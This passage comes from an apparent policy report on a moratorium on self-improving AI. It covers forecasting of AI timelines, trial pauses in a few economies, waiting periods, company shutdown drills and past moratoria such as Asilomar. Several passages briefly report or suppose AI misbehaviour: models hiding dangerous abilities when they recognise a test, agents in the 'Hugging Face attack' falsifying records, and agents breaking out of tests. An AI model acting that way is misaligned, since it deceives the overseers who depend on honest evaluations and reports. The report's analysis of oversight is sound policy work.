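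The AI Futures Project uses such a model to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The first version of the model used METR's time horizons to help estimate how much effective compute this would take. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added evidence from company revenue and from how much AI speeds up developers' work.

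The dates can shift quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 over three months in early 2026. Forecasters can reasonably respond to new evidence, but a law that started a pause on the date first predicted would have been about 18 months late by the revised forecast.

### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for events that will soon either happen or not, and the organisers score their forecasts. A common score is the square of the error. If someone gives a 70% chance to an event that happens, the error is 0.3 and the score is 0.09. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores zero. Over many questions, the scores help separate skill from luck.

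A forecasting tournament could ask whether independent evaluators will find that AI research has tripled in speed by the end of 2027. The forecasts would be useful, as would the forecasters' track records. Tournaments are much less useful for rare disasters. If a forecaster correctly puts the yearly chance of losing control of AI at 10%, there is still a 35% chance that ten years will pass without it happening.

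AI could make forecasting cheaper, but the evidence on its accuracy is mixed so far. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports four quarterly contests between AI systems and professional forecasters. The AI systems trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals also led each individual AI system on a more recent leaderboard. Some researchers claim that AI has matched superforecasters, but they often test it on past questions, and information about the answers may have leaked into the test.

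### The forecasting record

Many experts and forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Several AI systems did so in 2025. The UN panel reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

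The AI Futures Project, by contrast, overestimated the speed of some progress. In early 2026, it graded the 2025 predictions in its scenario *AI 2027* and found that progress on measurable quantities had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. A forecast between this one and the slower forecasts above would have been more accurate than either, though the record is short and mostly concerns benchmarks.

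The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent survey (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026) asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. Its definition was demanding, requiring AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If AGI arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

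A headline saying that experts expect AGI in 2050 would leave out that condition. The survey implies a roughly 40% chance (half of 80%) that AGI arrives by 2050. It also implies a substantial chance that AGI arrives much earlier, which matters more for a moratorium than the median does.

### Why forecasts disagree

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, early 2026 | A company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI | Median of mid-2028 |
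| FRI's experts, 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | AI and robots do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour | 0.4% by 2043 |

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. A company could automate its AI research long before AI outperformed the best lawyers or there were enough robots to replace builders. None of the three forecasts is about full recursive self-improvement, although the forecast for an automated coder comes closest.

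In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) reached their estimate by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps. They gave a 60% chance that suitable algorithms would be invented, 40% that AI would learn faster than people, and 16% that AI would become cheap enough to run. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, but think that each step is necessary for AI to transform the whole economy.

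A laboratory does not need cheap robots to automate its research, and it may not need AI to cost less than $25 an hour or the world to make vastly more chips. Removing those three requirements raises the forecast from 0.4% to about 9%. The forecast also includes a 30% chance that regulation stops progress, which makes it a poor argument against regulation. Removing that chance as well raises the result to about 13%. These estimates are rough, because the original probabilities depend on one another and are more than three years old.

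Other disagreements are about AI itself. People who expect fast progress think that agents' success in coding will carry over to choosing good research questions, while people who expect slow progress think coding is unusually easy to automate because the results are easy to check. The two groups also disagree about whether agents can get much more out of the available computing power or whether experiments will slow down the rest of the research. Measurements inside AI companies could help settle both points.

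Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that only about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if lawmakers knew which expert to trust, they would still face a wide range of possible dates. Most of the forecasts also predicted much slower progress than AI executives' warnings about imminent superintelligence imply.

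Changes in forecasts are surprisingly hard to track. In 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tried to check whether other experts had done the same, but some of its ranges are guesses because the experts stated their uncertainty in different ways.

### Evidence from interested parties

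The companies that build frontier models have the best data on recursive self-improvement. The UN panel says that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share, so confidence in a model's safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

Companies may have reasons to mislead people about how close they are to self-improving AI. One that is raising money may want to seem closer than it is, while one that fears a ban may want to seem further away. Outsiders need access to the companies' records to correct for this, because they can't just raise or lower every figure. Even METR could not publish much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic.

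Even tests that are run honestly can mislead. Models sometimes memorise answers that were in their training data, which inflates their scores. Models that recognise a test could deliberately hide a dangerous ability, so a forecaster who relies on the scores may miss it.

People also disagree about what incidents show. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute the UN panel's analysis of the Hugging Face attack. They argue that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They also argue against reading agents' written reasoning as evidence of human-like intentions. In their view, the law should hold the company liable, which does not require relying on disputed predictions of catastrophe.

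They are right that one attack from a badly secured test is weak evidence of how well-secured agents would behave, but the agents' behaviour can still matter. If agents falsify records, inspectors have a problem whether or not the agents have anything like a human intention. The practical test is whether the behaviour continues after companies fix their security, and outside investigators would need repeated access to find out.

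### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast about AI can change the outcome by changing what people do. Suppose a forecaster correctly says that there is a 20% chance of disaster if governments do nothing. The warning makes it 75% likely that governments will act, and acting would remove the danger. The chance of disaster is then 5%, and critics may later accuse the forecaster of exaggerating.

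Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that happens because people expect an intelligence explosion or a similar breakthrough in AI. People might protest, elect different governments or restrict AI, and so prevent what they expected. He criticises two well-known accounts of people gradually losing power to AI for including feedback that makes matters worse but none that holds AI back.

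Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Jedlička gives the standard example of a bank that fails because customers who expect it to fail withdraw their money. A confident forecast that China will soon have self-improving AI might lead American companies to hurry, and their haste might then alarm China.

His argument is a good reason to expect public reactions, but it does not help much in predicting their timing or effects. He accepts that a backlash could stop AI, fail to stop it or even strengthen the companies, and that nobody can foresee when it might come. The bills of 2026 suggest that alarm can reach legislators quickly.

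Forecasters can partly avoid the problem by making conditional forecasts. For example, they could give one probability of disaster if companies continue freely and another if a specified moratorium begins in 2027. Lawmakers need that comparison anyway. But only one of the conditions will come true, so nobody can score the other forecast.

### What better foresight would require

Independent evaluators could work permanently inside several companies and publish the same measurements every quarter. They could randomly assign research tasks to teams with and without the latest model and compare how long they take, which would be more reliable than asking employees how much faster they think it makes them. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were a start, but they were brief and covered only one company.

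Even good measurements may come too late. In the growth example from the start of the report, the second doubling takes less than four months longer in the slowing case than in the accelerating case, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup is far too uncertain to detect a difference that small. The difference is obvious by the fifth doubling, which takes 6.9 months in the accelerating case and 20.9 in the slowing case. But AI would already be 16 times as capable when that doubling began, and more than three years would have passed even in the accelerating case.

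Agreed warning signs would let people act sooner. The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed a scale from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (the means of controlling AI have fundamentally failed). For the scale to be useful in a law, each level would need a test, someone to carry it out and a required response.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a dangerous feedback loop exists, and that a warning sign appears in 90% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones. About two-thirds of warnings would be false, but a warning would still raise the estimated probability of danger from 5% to 32%, which could justify a short pause to investigate. The absence of a warning would lower it to 0.6%. Nobody has yet measured how accurate any warning sign for recursive self-improvement would be.

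A public institution could also publish forecasts with dates and probabilities, ask the same questions every few months, and report how accurate its forecasts were. FRI does part of this work, but it has no power to demand data from companies.

### What existing institutions can do

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is currently the only standing UN body with a mandate to assess AI regularly. It released its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September 2026, ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack that the brief examines. According to the brief, three conditions for losing control were present: a goal that conflicted with people's intentions, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel also warned that stopping this attack did not guarantee that people could control more capable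 agents.

According to its web page, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. The brief reviews how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk, but makes no recommendations, in keeping with the panel's mandate to inform policy without prescribing it. The mandate does not rule out probability estimates, which lawmakers could use.

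Some of the panel's predictions are also too vague to score. For example, the Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* reports that the panel expects self-improving AI to become more deeply embedded in the economy over time, but nobody could say in 2028 whether that forecast had been accurate.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* brings together research from many countries, so governments don't have to judge hundreds of papers themselves, but it can't supply information that AI companies don't disclose.

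Several governments have foresight units. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, and Singapore set up its Centre for Strategic Futures in 2009. Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it defunded the office in 1995. These units tend to produce scenarios and advice, which can improve a law's design, but they rarely publish probabilities that anyone could check against outcomes.

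A new international body might do more. According to Asianet Newsable (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres has welcomed the Finnish and Norwegian call to explore one. The body would need inspectors and agreed tests to determine when a model had crossed a capability threshold, and the call creates neither.

With money, access to companies and a couple of years, these institutions could reduce some of the uncertainty about a moratorium, but not all of it:

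| Unknown | Best source of evidence | What people could probably learn |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the feedback loop | Repeated measurements inside several companies | How much AI speeds up research now, but not how long the effect will last |
| Warning time | Role-play and incident reports | How fast institutions respond, but not how fast the danger would grow |
| Speed of safety research | Tests for known faults, with scored forecasts | Whether known faults are becoming rarer |
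| Size of the benefits | Expert panels and medical trials | What existing and specialised AI can do, but little about a general treatment for ageing |
| Leakage | Records of chips, staff and investment | Where the work could move, but not how much of it would |

More foresight would help most in deciding what a pause should cover and when to extend or end it. It is much less likely to settle whether to begin one, because evidence that the feedback loop will last may not arrive until the loop is well under way. Leakage is especially hard to predict because it depends on how companies and governments would respond to a restriction none of them has faced.

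## Could a moratorium in a few economies serve as a test?

Governments could look for some of the missing evidence by trying a moratorium in a few economies first. Those economies would stop work on self-improving AI for a limited time while the others continued, and governments would compare the results before deciding whether to stop more widely. Governments often introduce a new benefit or teaching method in a few districts first for the same reason.

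None of the American bills is designed as a test. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks a related question, whether a short pause should start in the United States, outside it or everywhere at once. But it already favours a global halt and treats the first countries to stop as the opening stage, whereas a test is worth running only if bad results could persuade people to give the idea up.

### Setting up the test

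Inspectors have to be able to check whatever the pausing economies stop. Large training runs are the easiest target, but *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing AI, warns that banning only those might leave companies free to improve algorithms. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on the total computing power a company uses for its own research, a progressive tax on use below the cap, and a separate limit on single training runs in case companies evade the cap.

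This would cover agents running thousands of small experiments as well as large runs. A test would be better without the tax, because using several measures at once makes it hard to tell which one had an effect. The cap would also restrict research that people do without AI, so the test would cover somewhat more than self-improving AI.

The rules also have to define where research takes place. An engineer in London can direct agents that run on chips in Texas for a company based in California. If the rules covered only chips inside the pausing economy, a company could comply just by renting chips abroad. The rules should therefore apply whenever the company, its researchers or its chips are in a pausing economy.

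Governments would volunteer, and a lottery would decide which of them paused. Without a lottery, the economies that paused would probably be those with the most cautious voters or the least to lose, so nobody could tell whether the pause caused any difference between them and the economies that didn't pause.

Twelve months seems a reasonable length for the test, since companies could wait out a six-month pause without changing much. A longer test would give better evidence on where staff and chips go, but would cost the pausing economies more.

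Before the test starts, the governments should publish the outcomes they will compare, along with at least a year of earlier data. Otherwise each side could later pick the results that suited it. The outcomes might include AI research jobs, investment, chips in use at home and rented abroad, breaches that inspectors find, and progress on known safety faults.

Forecasters could also predict each outcome in advance, once for an economy that pauses and once for one that doesn't. Normally only one of two conditional forecasts can be scored, but here both could be, because some economies would pause and others wouldn't.

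The main comparison would be the change in the pausing economies minus the change in the others. If AI research jobs fell by 10% where companies paused and rose by 5% elsewhere, the difference would be 15 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that hits every economy equally, such as a worldwide shortage of chips.

The law should contain an expiry date, and any extension should require a new vote. An independent board could end the test early under rules published at the start, as happens in many drug trials. One rule might be to end the test if the pausing economies had lost a fifth of their AI researchers.

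### What a small test could measure

Compliance is probably the most useful thing to test, because inspectors can create as many cases as they need. They could ask companies to hide small training runs at agreed times and see whether a second team of inspectors finds them. If the second team found 10 out of 20, its true detection rate would be at least 30%, with 95% confidence. In the earlier game between two states, a 24% chance of getting caught was enough to deter cheating when losing control was scored at minus 100 points. But a company that really wanted to cheat would try harder to hide its runs than one taking part in an exercise, so inspectors would detect real cheating less often.

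The test could also show where people and chips go when companies can't use them for frontier research. In *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, Fist and Khan argue that limits on automated AI research don't have to slow innovation overall, because staff and computing power could move to safety work or to tools for other fields. Payroll, visa and chip-rental records would show how many moved to such work and how many went abroad or sat idle.

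A test could easily measure economic cost, but the result would be hard to apply to a worldwide moratorium. Suppose a worldwide pause would cost people 3% of their income because useful new AI products would not exist. During a test, people in the pausing economies could still buy those products from abroad. They might lose only 1%, mostly because companies had moved abroad, which could not happen if everyone paused.

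Even a rough estimate of the loss from a pause could change some people's minds. In the earlier example, increasing that loss from 1 unit to 5 raised the chance of danger needed to justify a pause from 5% to 25%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% would therefore favor a pause at the lower estimate and oppose it at the higher one.

The test would add very little to what people know about the feedback loop itself, because the evidence on it would come from developers in the other economies, who would have produced it anyway.

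Comparing economies that pause with economies that go ahead may not reveal all of a technology's side effects. In the model in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), people learn both by scaling up a technology and by letting time pass, but doing the two separately can teach less than doing them together. Some side effects appear only when a technology has been in use at a large scale for a long time. A test may therefore miss them if it compares economies that are waiting with ones that have only just scaled up.

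### When research moves abroad

Suppose two economies each produce 100 units of AI research a year. One pauses and its output falls by 30, but 20 of those units move to the other. The pausing economy now produces 70 and the other 120. A simple comparison shows a gap of 50, although the world total has fallen by only 10, from 200 to 190.

| Research that moves | Pausing economy | Other economy | Gap between them | Fall in world total |
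|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 70 | 110 | 40 | 20 |
| 20 | 70 | 120 | 50 | 10 |
| 30 | 70 | 130 | 60 | 0 |

The gap is largest when the pause has achieved nothing.

More comparison economies would make this harder to notice. If the 20 units spread evenly over 19 other economies, each gains about 1%. The gap is then about 31, close to the local fall of 30, so the comparison looks sound even though the world total has fallen by only 10.

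The error can also go the other way. If the other economy relies on copying the one that paused, its own output might fall by 10. The gap would be only 20, but the world total would fall by 40.

Tracking the world total instead would still require the kind of forecast the test was supposed to make less necessary. There is no second world to compare it with, so someone would have to estimate what the total would have been without the pause.

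Economies that pause AI research could try to keep it from moving abroad. England tried something similar during the Industrial Revolution, when it banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reports that these bans were largely ineffective. AI researchers can also work for a foreign laboratory without emigrating, unless the rules forbid that too.

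A year-long test could nevertheless underestimate the problem. Companies can rent foreign chips within days, but they need much longer to build data centres abroad or persuade hundreds of families to move. They may not bother for a pause they know will end in a year. A ten-year moratorium would give them time to relocate and a good reason to do it.

Heavy leakage would be a strong argument against a few economies pausing alone, but it wouldn't show that a global pause would fail, because AI development would have fewer places to move. Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that a real pause would need major companies in several countries, most notably the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. On that view, a small test would lack the international coordination that a moratorium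 needs to work.

### Too few economies

Suppose one economy out of 20 pauses and its research then falls more than any other's. The fall might have another cause. Statisticians can check this with a placebo test, in which they treat each of the 20 economies in turn as the one that paused and calculate the gap between its actual research and the amount expected without a pause. If the economy that really paused has the largest gap, the result has a p-value of 1/20, or 5%. If the pause had no effect and the economy were chosen by lottery, it would still have the largest gap one time in 20.

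The p-value can't be lower than that, however large the effect. If one other economy has a larger gap by chance, the p-value rises to 10%, which most researchers would consider weak evidence.

The lowest possible p-value falls quickly as more economies pause. There are 190 ways to choose two economies out of 20 and 1,140 ways to choose three, so the minimum is about 0.5% with two and 0.09% with three. These figures assume that a lottery decides which economies pause. If governments decided for themselves, the p-values would not mean much.

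The 20 economies also have to be comparable. If the outcome measured is frontier research, most of them would produce almost none before, during or after the test, because nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. If one of those two countries paused and the other served as the comparison, the lowest possible p-value would be 1/2.

### Harms too rare to show up

Suppose three economies pause for a year while three others carry on, so that each group provides three economy-years of evidence, and no catastrophe happens in the group that carries on. If each economy's yearly chance of a catastrophe were p, the probability that all three would avoid one would be (1 − p)³. This falls to 5% when p is about 63%, so the result rules out, at 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above about 63%.

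Ruling out a yearly risk above 10% would take 29 quiet years, and ruling out one above 1% would take about 300. Few supporters of a moratorium think the yearly risk is near 63%, so the result would give them no reason to change their minds.

Counting more economies would not help either. If 20 economies went three years without a catastrophe, and their risks were independent, those 60 economy-years would suggest an annual risk of at most about 5%. But the worst catastrophes would cross borders. If one AI system could cause disaster everywhere, the 60 economy-years would be much closer to three observations than to 60.

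For the same reason, the test has no untouched comparison group. An AI system that escaped control in an economy that had not paused could do just as much damage in one that had. If that happened, the test would show no difference between the two groups, just as it would if there had been no catastrophe at all.

The same arithmetic limits what the test could show about whether pauses end on time. Even if all three pauses did, the chance that a pause overruns could still be as high as 63%. Governments would also be under unusual pressure to end them on time because the world would be watching. An overrun would be more informative, since it would show that even a short pause with a fixed end date can go wrong in the way Matthew Barnett fears.

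Researchers could instead count warning signs, such as agents breaking out of a test or falsifying records, because these are much more common than catastrophes. Since the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have reported similar but less serious incidents, according to Fist and Khan.

An economy that paused would have more inspectors and so would find more of its AI incidents. If it had four incidents and found them all, while another economy had ten and disclosed three, the pausing economy would look more dangerous. Every economy in the test, including those that had not agreed to pause, would need the same reporting rules and similar inspections. Researchers would also have to divide each economy's number of incidents by the amount of work its agents did, because an economy with fewer agents should have fewer incidents even if each agent is just as dangerous.

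### Which economies could take part

The 20 countries whose leaders or ministers signed the Finnish and Norwegian call in September are natural candidates, but most have no frontier developer. Finland could forbid its companies to use AI agents for AI research, or stop foreign developers from training models in Finnish data centres. Either rule would produce evidence about compliance and how easily computing power moves, but hardly any about RSI, since little RSI happens in Finland.

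Such countries might restrict the use of AI in offices, schools or hospitals because it is already widespread there. The results could be interesting, but they would provide very little evidence about stopping work on self-improving AI in a handful of American and Chinese laboratories.

Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A British pause would affect frontier research, but Google could move much of the work to its American offices. The United States could also run the test in a single state. California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but a researcher can move from San Francisco to Seattle without a visa, so leakage might be even worse than between countries.

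Only the United States and China could test a pause in most of the world's frontier research, and neither is likely to volunteer. They could still test some of the inspections. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying limits on rapid AI progress. Two inspection teams that tried to find hidden training runs in one American and one Chinese data centre would probably learn more about a global moratorium than 20 small countries could by pausing.

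### Fairness to the people who live there

Unlike people in a drug trial, who agree to take part and can usually leave, citizens of a pausing economy could consent only by voting and leave only by moving abroad. Researchers could lose their jobs and regions could lose investment, while the benefit of the evidence would go mostly to other countries.

People in the test economies would also get little protection in return for what they gave up, because the danger would continue elsewhere. This is the least fair part of the proposal. A worldwide moratorium would at least make people safer in exchange for their sacrifice, but a test would leave those who made it almost as exposed as everyone else.

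Most citizens might still lose little. If they could buy the same medicines and use the same released models as people elsewhere, they would lose mainly jobs, investment and tax revenue. Other governments should guarantee that access before the test starts, and could also share the losses. If three of 20 economies of equal size paused and each lost €1 billion, the other 17 could contribute €150 million each, leaving all 20 with the same loss.

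If economies were paid to take part, a poor government might agree for the money even though its people had more to gain from rapid growth and better medicine. A vote in parliament before the lottery would help. So would admitting only economies with a substantial AI industry, which would also improve the evidence.

### Small experiments instead of pauses

Joshua Gans wants to learn about AI by using it on a small scale instead of pausing it, because he thinks people can discover many harms only through use. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, argues that if people can't learn about the harms during a pause, they must push forward unless they are very worried.

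*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) applies the idea to unforeseen harms. Gans accepts that these are often difficult to reverse. He gives the example of social media, where many people now worry about children's mental health, but the platforms are so widespread that there is no simple regulatory solution. He argues that we still don't have to choose between having AI and not having it. More small experiments could reveal the harms while people can still limit the damage, and changes to institutions and infrastructure could make it easier to stop using AI if something goes wrong.

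For ordinary uses of AI, a lottery among smaller units, such as schools, is a much better test than a moratorium in a few economies. A school authority could choose 20 of its 40 schools by lottery to use an AI tutor. There are about 138 billion ways to choose them, so the small number of cases would no longer be a problem. Few pupils would change schools because of the tutor, and the authority could withdraw it if results got worse.

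Developers can also limit the release of a powerful model. Anthropic has given its Mythos model to only a few vetted organisations because it can find and exploit weaknesses in software, Channels TV reports. Fist and Khan point out that such early access lets defenders repair software before attackers have the same abilities.

The approach is weaker for self-improving AI. A restricted release limits outside users, but RSI happens inside the company, where staff typically use the best models for weeks or months before the public can. Limiting a test's computing power or length doesn't guarantee that an accident will be small either, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Gans's remedy depends on being able to limit the damage, and people who want a moratorium doubt that this is possible.

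His second recommendation may be more useful here. Before companies hand more research to AI, regulators could require them to show that their staff can take it over again. For example, a company might keep a working version of its training software that no agent has changed, and enough staff who understand it to continue the research without agents. Both precautions would make a later pause easier.

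### Waiting periods as a test

Amodei's proposed waiting period could also provide evidence. A regulator could use a lottery to set the wait for each significantly more capable model at 60 or 90 days, and see whether the longer wait led testers to find and fix more faults before the model began work on its successor. With eight models, four in each group, there are 70 possible assignments, so the lowest p-value the test could produce is 1.4%.

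It could learn part of this without a lottery by recording the day testers found each serious fault. A 90-day wait would be hard to justify if testers found nearly all the faults in the first month, and probably too short if they were still finding serious ones in the twelfth week.

Companies would object to a lottery that delayed their model 30 days longer than a competitor's. The objection would be fair, although the delays would even out somewhat over several models. It would be wise to exclude models that had already shown signs of danger, since a regulator should not leave their waiting time to chance.

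One big advantage of testing waiting periods rather than a complete stop is that people keep learning from new models. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a related policy they call an adaptive speed limit. A regulator caps the level a technology may reach at each date and revises future caps as evidence comes in. The company is free to move more slowly.

The regulator in their model doesn't know what the company has discovered, or exactly how far the company's interests differ from society's, so it looks for the policy with the best result in the worst case. If the company knows nothing extra, the regulator can do no better than choose the path itself, which the speed limit achieves. If the company does know more, it may hold back when it sees danger. In the model, the company is more willing to take risks than society is, so whenever it prefers to slow down, society is at least as well off.

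Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, with a finite number of technology levels, the speed limit is the only policy of this kind that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. This matters for any moratorium whose supporters promise to end it on time, since a government may make that promise sincerely and later see reason to break it.

The result assumes that there is only one company and that the regulator can measure the level of the technology, but measuring the level of AI is still difficult. With several companies in different countries, a strict limit in one country could send research to another, and the guarantee would no longer hold. An adaptive speed limit therefore addresses ignorance about the technology better than it addresses leakage.

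### Rehearsals at single companies

Anthropic is already doing something close to a rehearsal for a moratorium. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company has postponed initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that the company wanted the next generation to meet a higher safety standard and that no incident prompted the delay. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

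Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, monitoring and similar work, and more than 100 other employees are moving. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei admits it will make up for some of the lost time. Outsiders could then measure the build-up that critics of a pause worry about. For example, if training starts six weeks late but the finished model is only three weeks late, the company has recovered half the delay.

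The delay is a flawed test because there is no comparison company and Anthropic decides for itself whether the time was well spent. Publishing its safety targets beforehand and letting an outside evaluator judge whether it met them would make the test more informative, and Anthropic still has time to do so before January.

A stricter rehearsal could last two days. An embedded evaluator would order a company, without warning, to stop every agent working on AI research, then record how long the last one took to stop and how many the company had overlooked. This would be demanding at a company like Anthropic, which has tens of thousands of agents. It would also test whether engineers could keep essential systems working without the agents.

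Supporters of an early pause see practice as a benefit in itself. The blog post *AI pause* argues that pausing once would make it much easier to pause again, because people would already have built the machinery and seen that it was possible. This seems right for machinery such as inspections and shutdown procedures, but it is less certain for public support, because a pause that eliminated jobs without visible benefit could make the next one harder to pass. Companies and governments can avoid most of that risk by practising on a small scale first. A two-day drill would cost very little and would show whether a company could stop its own agents in that time, without waiting for a moratorium in three economies.

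## What have earlier and partial moratoria shown?

Scientists, governments and companies have paused risky work before. Almost none of those pauses involved self-improving AI, but they provide some evidence on whether people comply, whether they use the time well and whether a temporary pause ends.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. It asked colleagues around the world to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses. Genetic Literacy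 Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* describes the letter as a first in the history of science.

The signatories wanted these experiments to wait until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the organisms from spreading. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Nobody could enforce the request, but Berg later wrote that laboratories everywhere complied, though he is not a neutral witness because he had organised the moratorium.

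About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed that most of the paused recombinant DNA research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous would stay on hold. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into rules for the researchers it funded. It began relaxing the rules about three years later.

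The seven-month moratorium taught scientists little about how dangerous the work was. The people at Asilomar had almost no data, but they produced a way to work more safely without it. Direct tests of the danger became possible only after the work resumed. In 1979, for example, NIH scientists reported that a virus that causes tumours in mice was far less infectious when its DNA was inside bacteria.

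The dispute also outlasted the moratorium. Genetic Literacy Project notes that a fairly specific concern soon came to represent wider political, social and spiritual worries. In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. A panel of residents studied the question, and the council let the work resume under local rules in February 1977. By then, some researchers had moved their experiments to Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory in New York State.

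The rules that replaced the moratorium had gaps too. Stephen Hall's *Invisible Frontiers* (1987) describes the race to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1978, a Harvard team had to fly to a British military laboratory because the American rules allowed its method only under the strictest containment. A rival team working with Genentech built the insulin gene from chemicals, a method the rules restricted much less, and succeeded first.

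Asilomar is good evidence that specialists will stop work voluntarily if the pause is narrow and brief and they helped write the request. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, because in 1974 recombinant DNA had no products and hardly any investors, and biologists expected to publish their results, which made secret work less attractive. The biologists' precautions also relied on bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and nobody has an equivalent for a capable AI agent.

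### Dangerous viruses, 2012–17

In 2011, two research teams changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Biologists call work that gives a virus new abilities "gain-of-function" research. Supporters hoped it would reveal which natural strains might cause a pandemic, while critics feared the research itself might cause one. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting just over a year.

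The American government began a broader pause on 17 October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air between mammals, and asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Work funded privately or by other governments could continue. Francis Collins, then NIH director, told the *New York Times* that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had later made exceptions for ten of them.

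As part of this pause, the government paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. Gryphon's 2016 report ran to over 1,000 pages, but the firm had too little data on laboratory accidents to estimate the absolute risk with much confidence, so it mainly compared modified viruses with natural ones. An advisory board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight.

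The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the government adopted a system for reviewing such experiments case by case before funding them. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another pause on funding dangerous gain-of-function research until agencies had a stricter policy.

The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would likewise end once officials had issued rules. The virus case suggests that such a pause does end, though perhaps years late and without agreement on the danger. It also supports making incident reports compulsory. If laboratories had kept comparable accident records, the three-year pause might have produced a better estimate of the risk.

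### Genetically modified crops in Switzerland

Switzerland is the closest precedent for a single economy pausing a technology while studying it. On 27 November 2005, 55.7% of voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Field trials remained legal with a permit, and companies could still import approved GM products.

The government then funded a national research programme, NRP 59, with 12 million francs for about 30 projects. Some of the projects ran open-field trials of wheat genetically modified to better resist mildew. Vandals destroyed part of one trial near Zurich in 2008, and the researchers had to pay for fences and guards. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues calculated that every euro spent on research required another 1.26 euros for security, biosafety and official oversight (*Government regulation and public opposition create high additional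 costs for field trials with GM crops in Switzerland*, 2011).

In August 2012, the programme reported that it had found no harm to health or the environment from genetic modification itself. It also concluded that farmers could grow GM and conventional crops in the same area if they left enough distance between them, but that the GM crops then available would have earned Swiss farmers little extra money.

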